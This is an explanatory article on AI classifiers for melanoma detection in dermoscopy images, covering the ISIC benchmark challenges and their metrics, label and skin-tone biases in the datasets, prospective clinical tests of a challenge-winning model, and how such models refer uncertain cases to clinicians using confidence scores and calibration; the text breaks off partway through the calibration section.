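# Referring uncertain melanoma cases to clinicians: AI on dermoscopy images and the ISIC benchmark

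## How does AI read dermoscopy images for melanoma?

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment. Doctors look for it with dermoscopy, examining a skin lesion through a lit magnifier that shows structures below the surface. Computer programs can now score photographs from the same instrument, and most of these programs learn from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). A program can classify the lesions whose scores are clear-cut and send the others to a clinician. Patient safety then depends on which lesions the program classifies and how well the clinician assesses the rest.

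### Melanoma and its diagnosis

Melanoma makes up a small share of skin cancers, but *European consensus-based interdisciplinary guideline for melanoma. Part 1* (Garbe, Amaral and colleagues, 2025) attributes 90% of skin cancer deaths to it. *Towards Accurate Breslow Measurements* reports about 331,700 new cases and 58,700 deaths worldwide in 2022.

Survival from melanoma depends heavily on how far the cancer has spread. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute, reports five-year survival, excluding deaths from other causes, of 100% for patients whose melanoma is still only at its original site, 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34% once it has spread to distant parts of the body. These figures support removing melanomas early, but the gap probably overstates the benefit of earlier detection, because some early melanomas would never have spread.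 The rate of new US cases has more than tripled since 1975. The death rate rose from about 2.1 per 100,000 that year to a peak of 2.8 in 2009, then fell to 2.0 by 2024. Better treatment or the detection of many harmless tumours could explain why deaths have not risen as fast as cases.

To the naked eye, an early melanoma can look like an ordinary mole, partly because light reflecting off the outermost layer of skin hides what lies beneath. A dermatoscope reduces this reflection with either a film of liquid between lens and skin or polarised light. Clinicians can then see the pigment network, dots, globules, streaks, blood vessels and blue-grey or white areas (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*). Shiny white structures and pseudopods (finger-like projections of pigment at the lesion's edge) are stronger evidence of melanoma because they seldom appear in benign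 lesions. Irregular pigment and a blue-white veil appear in more melanomas than these signs do, but also in more harmless moles, so no single sign is enough to judge every lesion.

Doctors therefore use dermoscopy to decide whether to remove a lesion, and the final diagnosis is made from the removed tissue. The guideline by Garbe and colleagues requires histopathology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope, whenever a doctor suspects melanoma. *Cutaneous melanoma* (Amaral, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2024) recommends removing the whole lesion with a narrow rim of normal skin. The pathologist's report then includes the tumour's thickness to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, since thicker tumours are more likely to spread.

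Researchers usually judge both clinicians and programs against histopathology, which is an imperfect reference standard for melanoma. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists independently read slides from 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 that the panel finally classed as non-invasive melanoma, the earliest form. The panel's diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's in 14.9% of cases. Agreement on everyday moles is presumably better, because these lesions had already worried a dermatologist enough to remove them. Still, a program trained on one pathologist's labels learns from some wrong ones, and a few of its apparent errors will be errors in the label.

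### How accurate clinicians are

Two rates describe how well a clinician or a program tells melanoma from other lesions. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the reader calls melanoma. Specificity is the share of lesions without melanoma that the reader calls benign. Anyone can reach 100% on one rate by giving up the other. For example, a doctor who removes every mole misses no melanomas but also removes every benign mole. A fair comparison therefore has to consider both rates, or compare one while the other is held fixed.

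*How accurate is dermoscopy compared to visual inspection of the skin*, a 2018 Cochrane review of 104 studies, compares the two methods at a fixed specificity of 80%. Clinicians who saw the patient in person had a sensitivity of 92% with dermoscopy and 76% without it. Among 1,000 suspicious lesions, 120 of them melanomas, clinicians would detect 110 of the melanomas with dermoscopy and 91 with the naked eye, with the same number of false alarms in each case.

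A computer program has only the image to work from, as did the clinicians in 60 of the datasets that Cochrane pooled. Those clinicians had a sensitivity of 81% with dermoscopy images, 11 points lower than clinicians who examined patients in person, at the same specificity of 80%. The two figures come from different studies of different lesions, so the gap does not measure exactly how much sensitivity doctors lose by not seeing the patient. It does mean that outperforming doctors at reading images is not enough to show that a program would outperform them in a clinic.

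A clinician's training matters at least as much as the instrument, so referring a case can lead to very different results depending on the clinician. Chen, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Skin Cancer Diagnosis by Lesion, Physician, and Examination Type*, pooled 100 studies and grouped readers by experience. Experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy reached a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3% for melanoma, compared with 76.9% and 89.1% without it. In this analysis, they therefore caught more melanomas with dermoscopy but also raised more false alarms. Dermoscopy made little difference for inexperienced dermatologists (78.0% sensitivity with it, 78.3% without). Primary care physicians' sensitivity rose from 37.5% to 49.5% with dermoscopy, but they still missed about half of the melanomas. Jones, Jurascheck and colleagues (2019), in *Dermoscopy for melanoma detection and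 triage in primary care*, also warn that dermoscopy may be no better than naked-eye examination when the user is untrained.

### From photograph to score

A dermoscopy photograph is stored as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. A classifier turns these numbers, often hundreds of thousands of them, into a single number. Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks. *The role of artificial intelligence in the management of liver diseases* explains this design in general terms. The network slides many small square templates, called kernels, across the image. The result is a high number where a patch of the image matches the kernel and low or zero elsewhere, so each kernel produces a map of where its pattern occurs. A pooling step shrinks the maps to save computation. Later layers repeat the process on these maps, which lets them combine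 edges and colour changes into something like an irregular border. The last layers take a weighted sum of the remaining values.

That sum, z, can be any number. A final formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a melanoma score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives about 0.88, and a z of −2 gives about 0.12.

The kernels start out as random numbers, or as values carried over from a network trained on other pictures, and training adjusts them. The computer runs labelled images through the network and computes a penalty that is large when a melanoma scores near 0 or a benign lesion near 1. It then shifts every kernel and weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. When melanomas are rare, the network can achieve a low penalty by scoring everything near 0. To counter this, *Evidence-Driven Differential Diagnosis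 of Malignant Melanoma* (2026), which uses ISIC's 2020 data, weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. Melanomas make up 1.8% of those images, so a mistake on one melanoma adds about as much to the penalty as the same mistake on 55 benign lesions. This weighting also makes scores higher than the true chance of melanoma, so a score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance.

Wei, Tada and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*, trace the modern era of the field to a convolutional network that classified skin cancers about as well as board-certified dermatologists, after training on a collection roughly a hundred times larger than earlier ones. However, networks trained this way learn any feature that separates the labels, and Wei and colleagues note that ink marks and scale bars in the photograph can sway the result.

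To turn a score into a decision, someone chooses a threshold, and the program labels every lesion scoring at or above it as melanoma. *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning of ResNet50 for High-Sensitivity Melanoma Detection on Dermoscopic Images* (2026) adapts a standard 50-layer network to classify lesions. On 3,826 test images, with the threshold at 0.5, its sensitivity was 87.6% and its specificity 89.1%. A lower threshold would catch more melanomas but raise more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to remove a harmless mole, so nothing in the network itself makes 0.5 the right choice.

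### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity classifies 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. This 2% prevalence is close to that of the ISIC 2020 images. The results would be as follows.

| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier calls it melanoma | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Classifier calls it benign | 2 | 882 | 884 |
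| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The classifier's sensitivity is 18 out of 20 and its specificity is 882 out of 980. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. A rule that calls every lesion benign would have a higher accuracy, 98%, because it would be right about all 980 lesions without melanoma, even though it would miss all 20 melanomas. When melanoma is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how a reader classifies benign lesions.

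For a patient told that a lesion is benign, the relevant measure is negative predictive value, the share of lesions called benign that are benign. Here it is 882 out of 884, or 99.8%, but calling every lesion benign would score 98%, because 98% of the lesions are harmless. Negative predictive value also changes with prevalence, even if the classifier stays the same, so a figure from one clinic can't simply be applied to another. In the in-person studies that Cochrane reviewed, the median share of melanomas was 12%. At that prevalence, the same classifier would miss 12 melanomas among 804 benign verdicts, and the risk that a lesion called benign is a melanoma would rise from about 2 in 1,000 to about 15 in 1,000.

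All of these measures depend on the threshold. To judge the scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. This probability equals the area under a plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0. With 20 melanomas and 980 benign lesions, there are 19,600 pairs of one melanoma and one benign lesion, and an AUC of 0.95 means that the melanoma has the higher score in 18,620 of them. Flipping a coin gives 0.5, and so does calling every lesion benign, since ties count as half. The ResNet50 classifier above had an AUC of 0.956.

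AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the threshold is well placed. If every melanoma scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and every benign lesion scores below 0.2, the AUC is 1, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 misses every melanoma. *Evidence-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Malignant Melanoma* criticises an earlier model for a milder form of this problem, a high AUC with poor sensitivity. It sets its own threshold by Youden's J statistic, which picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is greatest. This rule still implies a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. In the table, one more melanoma found adds 1/20 to the sum and one more false alarm subtracts 1/980, so the rule gives one missed melanoma the same weight as 49 false alarms. A clinic might well want a different weighting.

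### Answering some cases and referring the rest

The classifier described so far must label every lesion, including those that score close to the threshold. Selective prediction removes this requirement by giving each prediction a confidence score, which is meant to be low when the prediction is likely to be wrong, and withholding the prediction when that score is too low. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) suggests keeping withheld predictions as tentative candidates to be handled separately, for instance by an expert.

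Retained cases are those the model answers, and referred cases are those it passes to a clinician instead. Coverage is the share of all cases that are retained. If the model answers on 800 of 1,000 lesions, coverage is 80%.

The idea of referring uncertain cases goes back to Chow's rule, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) summarises as predicting the most likely class when confidence is high enough and rejecting the case otherwise. The confidence required depends on the penalties for wrong answers and referrals. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a referral 0.1. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.05, so the model should give it. At 80%, the expected penalty is 0.2, so the model should refer the case. If the melanoma score were a true probability, the model would then answer "melanoma" at 0.9 or above, answer "benign"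 at 0.1 or below, and refer everything in between. For melanoma, the two thresholds should not be symmetric, since a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

Developers often choose the coverage first, meaning the share of cases the model classifies itself, because a clinic has only so many appointments. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls this step coverage-calibration. To reach 80% coverage, developers rank a set of trial cases by confidence and set the cut-off just above the lowest fifth. A stricter cut-off usually means fewer errors among the retained cases but more work for the clinician. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes this tension between coverage and accuracy.

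A human reader's doubt about a diagnosis can help identify mistakes. In the German study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The expert panel disagreed with 52.5% of the diagnoses at level 2 and 18.4% at level 5. Sending the low-confidence lesions for another opinion would have caught a disproportionate share of the mistakes, but not all of them.

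The same arithmetic applies to a program. The classifier in the table made 100 errors on 1,000 lesions. If it refers 200 lesions at random, about 80 errors remain among the other 800, and its error rate is still about 10%. Referral lowers the error rate only if the classifier tends to be less confident in the predictions it gets wrong. Suppose the 200 least confident predictions include 60 of the 100 errors. Referring those lesions lowers the error rate on the rest to 40 out of 800, or 5%, without changing the classifier. The program would have been wrong on 30% of the lesions the clinician receives.

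## What does the ISIC benchmark measure?

A classifier's error rate, with or without referral, depends on the lesions researchers test it on. Most of the lesions used for dermoscopy come from ISIC, a partnership of hospitals, universities and companies. ISIC says its archive holds more than 500,000 public images, though about 400,000 of these are small crops from whole-body photographs, added in 2024. Since 2016 ISIC has also run public competitions, which it calls challenges. The organisers release labelled images for training, withhold the labels of a separate test set, and rank entries by how well they classify the test images. Researchers keep using the images for years afterwards, which has made them the field's standard benchmark.

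### Five dermoscopy challenges

*Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (Gutman, Codella and colleagues, 2016) describes the first ISIC challenge, which had 900 training images and 379 test images. The organisers ranked entries by average precision. They sorted the test images from highest to lowest melanoma score, calculated the share of melanomas among the images down to and including each melanoma, and averaged those shares. Random scores would give about 0.2, and the winning entry reached 0.637. The winner's AUC was 0.804, and at the threshold where it caught 95% of melanomas, it correctly identified only 22.7% of the benign lesions as benign.

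Sources disagree about how many melanomas this first set contained. Gutman and colleagues report 273 in the training images (30.3%), and *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* gives the same percentage. *Deep Learning Ensembles for Melanoma Recognition in Dermoscopy Images* (2016) reports 173 (19.2%), plus 75 in the test images (19.8%). The lower count is almost certainly right, at least for the test set, because the winning entry's accuracy of 85.5%, sensitivity of 50.7% and specificity of 94.1% are consistent only if about 20% of the test images were melanomas.

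*Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (Codella, Gutman and colleagues, 2018) reports on the 2017 challenge, which added seborrheic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, as a third diagnosis. The organisers ranked entries by the mean of two AUCs, one for melanoma and one for seborrheic keratosis. The winner's mean was 0.911, but its AUC for melanoma alone was 0.868. The entry that did best on seborrheic keratosis had a melanoma AUC of 0.856, yet at the standard threshold of 0.5 it caught only 10.3% of the melanomas. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so this did not lower the entry's ranking. The organisers also combined all the entries into one program, which had a melanoma AUC of 0.892, higher than any of the three leading entries.

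In 2018 the organisers moved to a much larger collection, HAM10000. *Decoding skin cancer classification* reports that its images came from a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia, and the Medical University of Vienna, and took two decades to collect. The 10,015 images cover seven diagnoses. Ordinary moles are the most common, with 6,705 images, and dermatofibromas (firm, harmless nodules) are the least common, with 115. Melanomas make up 1,113 of the images.

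The organisers also changed the ranking metric to balanced accuracy, which is the share of images that a program classifies correctly within each diagnosis, averaged over all the diagnoses. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasons. Plain accuracy favours programs that fit the test set's mix of diagnoses, which may be quite different from a clinic's. AUC includes performance at sensitivities too low to matter to a doctor.

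The winner scored 0.885. The score weights seven diagnoses equally, so melanoma contributes only a seventh of it, which makes it a poor guide to which program detects melanoma best. The fourth-place entry had a higher melanoma AUC than the winner (0.959 against 0.949) and a higher plain accuracy (89.6% against 85.1%). The test set also contained 316 images from clinics in Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, none of which had supplied training images. Most entries did worse on these images, although the winner did better, and programs with similar overall scores differed widely in how well they performed on them.

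Researchers still use this collection. *A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection* (2026) groups the seven diagnoses into two classes, melanoma and everything else. It uses the 10,015 training images instead of the official test set, so its results can't be compared directly with the 2018 results.

The 2019 challenge added BCN20000, a collection from Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. The challenge had 25,331 training images in eight diagnoses, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021). The test set had a ninth class, "none of the others", for conditions absent from the training images. The best balanced accuracy was 63.6%, or 60.7% without outside training data. A program that never recognised the ninth class could still have scored 8/9, or 88.9%, so at least 25 of the 36 points that the winner lost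 came from errors on the eight known diagnoses.

Entrants fitted their programs closely to whatever metric the organisers chose. *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* (2019) describes a 2019 entry and reports a search through every combination of eight model configurations for the one with the highest mean sensitivity across diagnoses, which is the same as balanced accuracy.

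In the 2020 challenge, programs again had only to decide whether a lesion was melanoma, but they were also given information about the patient. Dermatologists compare a lesion with others on the same person, because an odd-looking mole is more worrying when the rest look ordinary. They call this the ugly duckling sign. To let programs make the same comparison, Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues assembled 33,126 training images from 2,056 patients, with a code linking each patient's images (*A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, 2021). Only 584 images were melanomas. The organisers ranked more than 3,300 teams by AUC.

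*Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020) describes the winning entry, which combined 18 networks and reached an AUC of 0.949. It made little use of the patient's other lesions. Four of the networks used data such as age, sex, body site and the number of images of that patient, but none compared one lesion with another. The networks that used images alone did better overall.

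Ha and colleagues also found that scores become unstable when melanomas are this rare. During the competition, teams could see their AUC on a public test set about a tenth the size of the training set. If the two sets had the same share of melanomas, the public set contained only about 58. For single networks, AUC on the public set had almost no correlation with AUC in the winning team's own checks, which used much more data.

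| Challenge | Training images | Share of melanomas | Ranking metric | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 900 | 19% | Average precision | 0.637 |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 19% | Mean AUC for two diagnoses | 0.911 |
| 2018 | 10,015 | 11% | Balanced accuracy, seven classes | 0.885 |
| 2019 | 25,331 | 18% | Balanced accuracy, nine classes | 0.636 |
| 2020 | 33,126 | 1.8% | AUC for melanoma | 0.949 |

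These scores are no longer current, and they don't measure progress over time because the images, the diagnoses and usually the metric changed from one year to the next.

### Whole-body photographs and partial AUC

The 2024 challenge stopped using dermoscopy images. ISIC said it wanted to encourage programs that work outside specialist clinics, where patients or non-expert doctors take the pictures and the program helps decide who should see a dermatologist. *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes the training images. A booth with 92 cameras photographs all the exposed skin at once, and software cuts out a 15-millimetre square around each lesion. The set contains 401,059 of these crops from 1,042 patients at seven centres.

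The crops average 133 pixels across. *Artificial intelligence in three-dimensional total-body photography for skin cancer surveillance* gives the finest resolution of such photographs as about 0.1 mm per pixel, compared with less than 0.01 mm for dermoscopy. At 0.1 mm per pixel, the photographs are too coarse to show structures such as an irregular pigment network. Entries also had to detect any skin cancer, not only melanoma. Of the 393 cancers in the training set, 157 were melanomas, or about one melanoma for every 2,550 crops.

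The organisers ranked entries by partial AUC, which counts only performance at sensitivities above 80%. On a plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, this is the area under the curve and above a horizontal line at 80%. The strip above that line is 0.20 high and 1 wide, so a perfect program scores 0.20, while guessing scores 0.02. Dividing the score by 0.20 gives the average specificity across sensitivities from 80% to 100%. For example, a partial AUC of 0.16 means an average specificity of 80%.

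This metric addresses the objection to ordinary AUC that Codella and colleagues had raised in their report on the 2018 challenge. Few doctors would use a cancer test that misses half the cancers, so performance at that setting should not decide a ranking. Suppose program A ranks 80% of cancers above every benign lesion and the other 20% above exactly half of them. Program B ranks every cancer above exactly 90% of the benign lesions. Both have an AUC of 0.90, but to find every cancer, A must raise false alarms on half the benign lesions and B on only a tenth. A's partial AUC is therefore 0.10 and B's is 0.18.

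ISIC has not released the 2024 test images or their labels, so researchers have to set aside some of the training images as a test set. Scores from papers that split the images differently are not comparable.

MILK10k, a newer benchmark, uses dermoscopy images again. ISIC (2025) describes 5,240 training lesions and 479 test lesions with hidden labels, each with a dermoscopy image, an ordinary close-up photograph and accompanying data. This is closer to what a clinician has to work with, but the test set is small. If 11% of its lesions were melanomas, as in HAM10000, it would contain about 53, and each missed melanoma would lower sensitivity by almost two percentage points.

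### Which lesions, and whose labels

Most dermoscopy images show lesions that someone thought worth photographing. The 2020 images came largely from clinics for people at high risk of melanoma, and Rotemberg and colleagues kept only melanomas and the kinds of benign lesion that resemble them. Kurtansky and colleagues warn that such collections under-represent ordinary benign lesions, and that the effect on programs trained on them is uncertain. Their own dataset, designed to include every lesion above 2.5 mm on the patients it covers, suggests how strong the selection is: clinicians had individually tagged only 5.5% of the lesions in it. Dermoscopy training sets probably contain few lesions like the other 94.5%.

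A related weakness is that most of the benign labels were not confirmed by biopsy. In the 2020 training set, histopathology confirmed all 584 melanomas, but 31,118 of the benign lesions, 94% of all the images, were never biopsied. Clinicians had either watched them for at least six months without seeing a malignant change or agreed from their appearance that they were harmless. In SLICE-3D, about 99.7% of the lesions were labelled benign because a dermatologist had examined the patient's skin and the records showed no biopsy. Nearly all of these labels are presumably right, because most lesions are harmless. But either set could contain a slow-growing melanoma labelled benign, and a program that identified it as melanoma would be marked wrong.

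Unbiopsied lesions also make the test easier. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) report in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* that the 2020 winner's AUC was 0.949 on the whole test set but 0.854 on the lesions with histopathology. This means the winner ranked a benign lesion as more suspicious than a melanoma in about 5% of pairs overall, but in about 15% of pairs where a doctor had been worried enough to biopsy the benign lesion.

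AUC is an average over pairs of one melanoma and one benign lesion, so the two figures can be reconciled. In the training set, 96% of the benign lesions had no biopsy. If the test set had the same mix, an AUC of 0.953 against unbiopsied lesions and 0.854 against biopsied ones would average 0.949. The headline score would then depend almost entirely on distinguishing melanomas from lesions that no doctor had chosen to remove. Histopathology labels are also imperfect, since expert pathologists often disagreed in the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, but using them for both melanomas and benign lesions applies the same standard to each.

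Because of a clerical error, the 2020 training set includes 425 exact copies of images. The counts in *Double-Condensing Attention Condenser* imply that only three of these are melanomas, so their effect is probably small. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) points out that datasets from different years also overlap, which is more of a concern. If researchers train a network on one year's data and test it on another's, the test may include images from the training set, and the network may score well by memorizing them. The survey also describes a set that Cassidy and colleagues curated from the 2016 to 2020 challenges, with 7,848 training and 1,962 validation images. Half of these are melanomas, a far higher share than in any clinic.

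Few of the images show dark skin. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) describes the patients in the 2017 and 2020 training data as mostly white and Western. Kurtansky and colleagues could not record skin tone for SLICE-3D, so researchers can't use its labels to check directly whether a program does worse on darker skin.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei mainly study artefacts, especially the rulers and surgical ink that appear in many ISIC photographs. Every melanoma in the 2020 set had a biopsy and hardly any benign lesion did, so if clinicians mark lesions more often when they plan to remove them, ink becomes a clue to the label. The paper describes an earlier experiment by Winkler and colleagues that used two images of each of 130 lesions, one with ink and one without. The ink sharply lowered a network's specificity and also reduced its AUC.

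Winkler's network and training data were proprietary, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei recreated the bias with ISIC images. They removed benign images that contained ink from the training data and duplicated melanoma images that contained ink. They then added a second output to detect ink from the network's internal features, and trained the network to classify lesions while making ink harder to detect from those features. This reduced the bias. Because they had deliberately exaggerated the link between ink and melanoma, the experiment doesn't measure how much ink biases a network trained on the ISIC images as released.

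### A challenge winner on lesions due for biopsy

Marchetti and colleagues later tested the 2020 winner on new patients, under the name ADAE ("All Data Are Ext"). On the 2019 test set, the program had a melanoma AUC of 0.970, compared with 0.949 for that year's top-ranked program. Before the study began, they fixed the threshold at the score where ADAE had detected 95% of melanomas in the 2020 test set.

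The patients attended dermatology clinics in New York and New Jersey between September 2021 and June 2022, and all had agreed to a biopsy to rule out melanoma. For each lesion, the dermatologist picked the most representative dermoscopy image, and ADAE scored it before the pathology result was known. The biopsy went ahead whatever the score, and the pathologists did not see the score. Every lesion in the study therefore had a histopathology label, unlike most lesions in the challenge.

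The study included 603 lesions from 435 patients. Ninety-five of the lesions were melanomas, about half of them non-invasive.

| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE score above threshold | 92 | 318 | 410 |
| ADAE score below threshold | 3 | 190 | 193 |
| Total | 95 | 508 | 603 |

Sensitivity was 96.8% (95% confidence interval 91.1% to 98.9%), and specificity was 37.4%. The threshold therefore transferred well from the challenge to the clinic. The AUC of 0.857 is well below the winning score of 0.949 but almost the same as the 0.854 on biopsied lesions from the 2020 test set. This suggests that ADAE performed no worse on new patients, and that the winning score overstated how well ADAE separates melanomas from other lesions that worry dermatologists.

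If the clinics had followed ADAE's results, they would have avoided 190 biopsies of lesions that were not melanomas and missed three melanomas, or 1.6% of the lesions that scored negative. Pham and colleagues warn that a biopsy for every positive score would create a great deal of unnecessary work, since about six in ten of the lesions without melanoma scored positive. Those false positives led to no extra biopsies in this study because the patients were all due for one anyway. The warning matters more for a clinic that would use ADAE on lesions no dermatologist had yet picked out.

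The dermatologists also estimated each lesion's chance of being melanoma, before and after seeing the ADAE score. Their AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.816, still below ADAE's own. After seeing the score, they said they would have skipped the biopsy for 175 lesions, four of them melanomas. Following ADAE alone would have avoided slightly more biopsies and missed one fewer melanoma, though a difference of one melanoma could easily be chance.

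To check whether dermatologists had enrolled only certain kinds of lesion, Marchetti and colleagues tested ADAE on 408 other lesions biopsied during the same period. Its AUC was 0.862, and it caught all 25 melanomas. Other limits are harder to dismiss. All the patients came from one cancer centre, and a single dermatologist contributed 389 of the 603 lesions. Among the five dermatologists who enrolled the most, ADAE's specificity ranged from 45% to 0%, and it flagged all 27 of one doctor's lesions without melanoma. Of the participants, 96% were White, and none of the lesions came from people with the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which classify skin by colour and response to sun. ISIC has since added the study's images to its archive, with histopathology labels and skin types, so other researchers can test their own programs on them.

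In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) tested ADAE more widely, on 1,910 suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals. They photographed each lesion six times and averaged the scores. After setting the threshold on one hospital's lesions, they tested ADAE on the other 1,571, of which 653 were melanomas. ADAE caught more melanomas than dermatologists who had examined the patients (92.2% sensitivity versus 73.4%), but it also raised more false alarms (67.3% specificity versus 82.8%).

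The program's AUC of 0.916 in the German test was also higher than in the American study. The extra photographs and the larger lesions may both have helped. In the German data, AUC was about 0.80 on lesions up to 6 mm across and roughly 0.9 on larger ones. These smaller lesions made up 57% of the American study but only 32% of the German test. Differences in patients' lesions alone can therefore make a program's AUC differ between two hospitals.

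Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, found only 11 prospective studies that tested AI on dermoscopy images. The programs and dermatologists performed about equally well, but the studies had a high risk of bias, particularly in how they selected patients.

### No credit for refusing

The dermoscopy challenges ranked programs on their answers to every test image. A program gained nothing by referring a case to a doctor, and none of the ranking metrics measured whether its wrong answers were its least confident ones. The closest option to referral was the ninth class in 2019, "none of the others", which tested whether programs could recognise conditions missing from the training images. A melanoma that looks just like a mole belongs to a known class, so "none of the others" would be the wrong answer, even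 though a program in a clinic ought to refer that lesion.

Competing on AUC can even remove information needed for referral. The 2020 winner converted each network's scores to ranks before averaging them, which suits AUC because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A final score of 0.95 then means roughly that an image ranked above 95% of the others. The top 5% of the 2020 training set would be about 1,656 images, but the whole set contains only 584 melanomas, so most images with scores that high would have to be benign. Chow's rule for referral requires a probability, not a rank. Marchetti and colleagues replaced the ranks with the average logarithm of the networks' scores, which can be computed for a single lesion but is still not a probability.

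ADAE's output can nonetheless help identify the lesions on which it performs poorly. Heinlein and colleagues sorted their test lesions into five levels by ADAE's confidence. Its AUC was 0.531, barely better than guessing, on the 240 lesions at the lowest level and 0.990 on the 232 at the highest. The sorting itself may explain part of this gap, since lesions with similar scores are hard for any program to rank.

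## How does a model measure its own uncertainty?

The confidence scores that need the least computation use the probabilities that the classifier already produces. Other methods run the classifier several times, compare the image with the training images, or train a network to withhold a prediction when it is uncertain. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, but in most tests they differ much less in how well they find errors.

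### Highest class probability and entropy

The simplest confidence score is the probability of the predicted class. For a melanoma classifier with a threshold of 0.5, this is the larger of p and 1 − p. A lesion with a melanoma probability of 0.05 gets the label "benign" with a confidence of 0.95. With more than two diagnoses, the network produces one number, z, for each diagnosis, and the softmax formula converts these numbers to probabilities that add up to 1:

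p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

The highest of these probabilities is the confidence score, which researchers often call the softmax baseline.

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the diagnoses. The formula is H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j. For two classes, it becomes H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which ranges from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when the two are equally likely.

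| Melanoma probability | −p log₂ p | −(1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) | Entropy (bits) | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.464 | 0.258 | 0.722 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.216 | 0.070 | 0.286 | 0.95 |

With two classes, both scores depend only on how far p is from 0.5, so they rank lesions in the same order and lead to the same referrals. With more classes they can disagree. If two diagnoses have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each, the entropy is 2.16 bits, although the highest probability is still 0.5. This seldom matters much in practice. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares the two scores on everyday images in ten classes and finds that they rank the images almost identically.

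### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Neural networks are usually overconfident. The one in *ShiftGuard* had an average confidence of 98.1% on a set of 1,000 images but classified only 92.4% of them correctly.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

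ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose 800 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.98 and are right 95% of the time, while the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.75 and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.054.

Temperature scaling is the most common remedy. It divides every z by the same number, T, before converting the results to probabilities. For two classes, p becomes 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)), so when T = 2, a z of 2 gives a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the outcomes on labelled images kept out of training.

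That choice of T treats errors the same at every probability. McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, argue that calibration should focus on the probabilities where it could change a decision, and they modify temperature scaling to do this. For example, if a clinic would remove any lesion with a melanoma probability above 0.2, correcting a prediction from 0.7 to 0.8 would not change its decision.

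### Why calibration is not enough

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for referral. In a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, a classifier could give every lesion a melanoma probability of 0.02. It would label every lesion benign with a confidence of 0.98 and be right 98% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero. But because every lesion would get the same score, the clinic could not use the scores to choose which lesions to refer.

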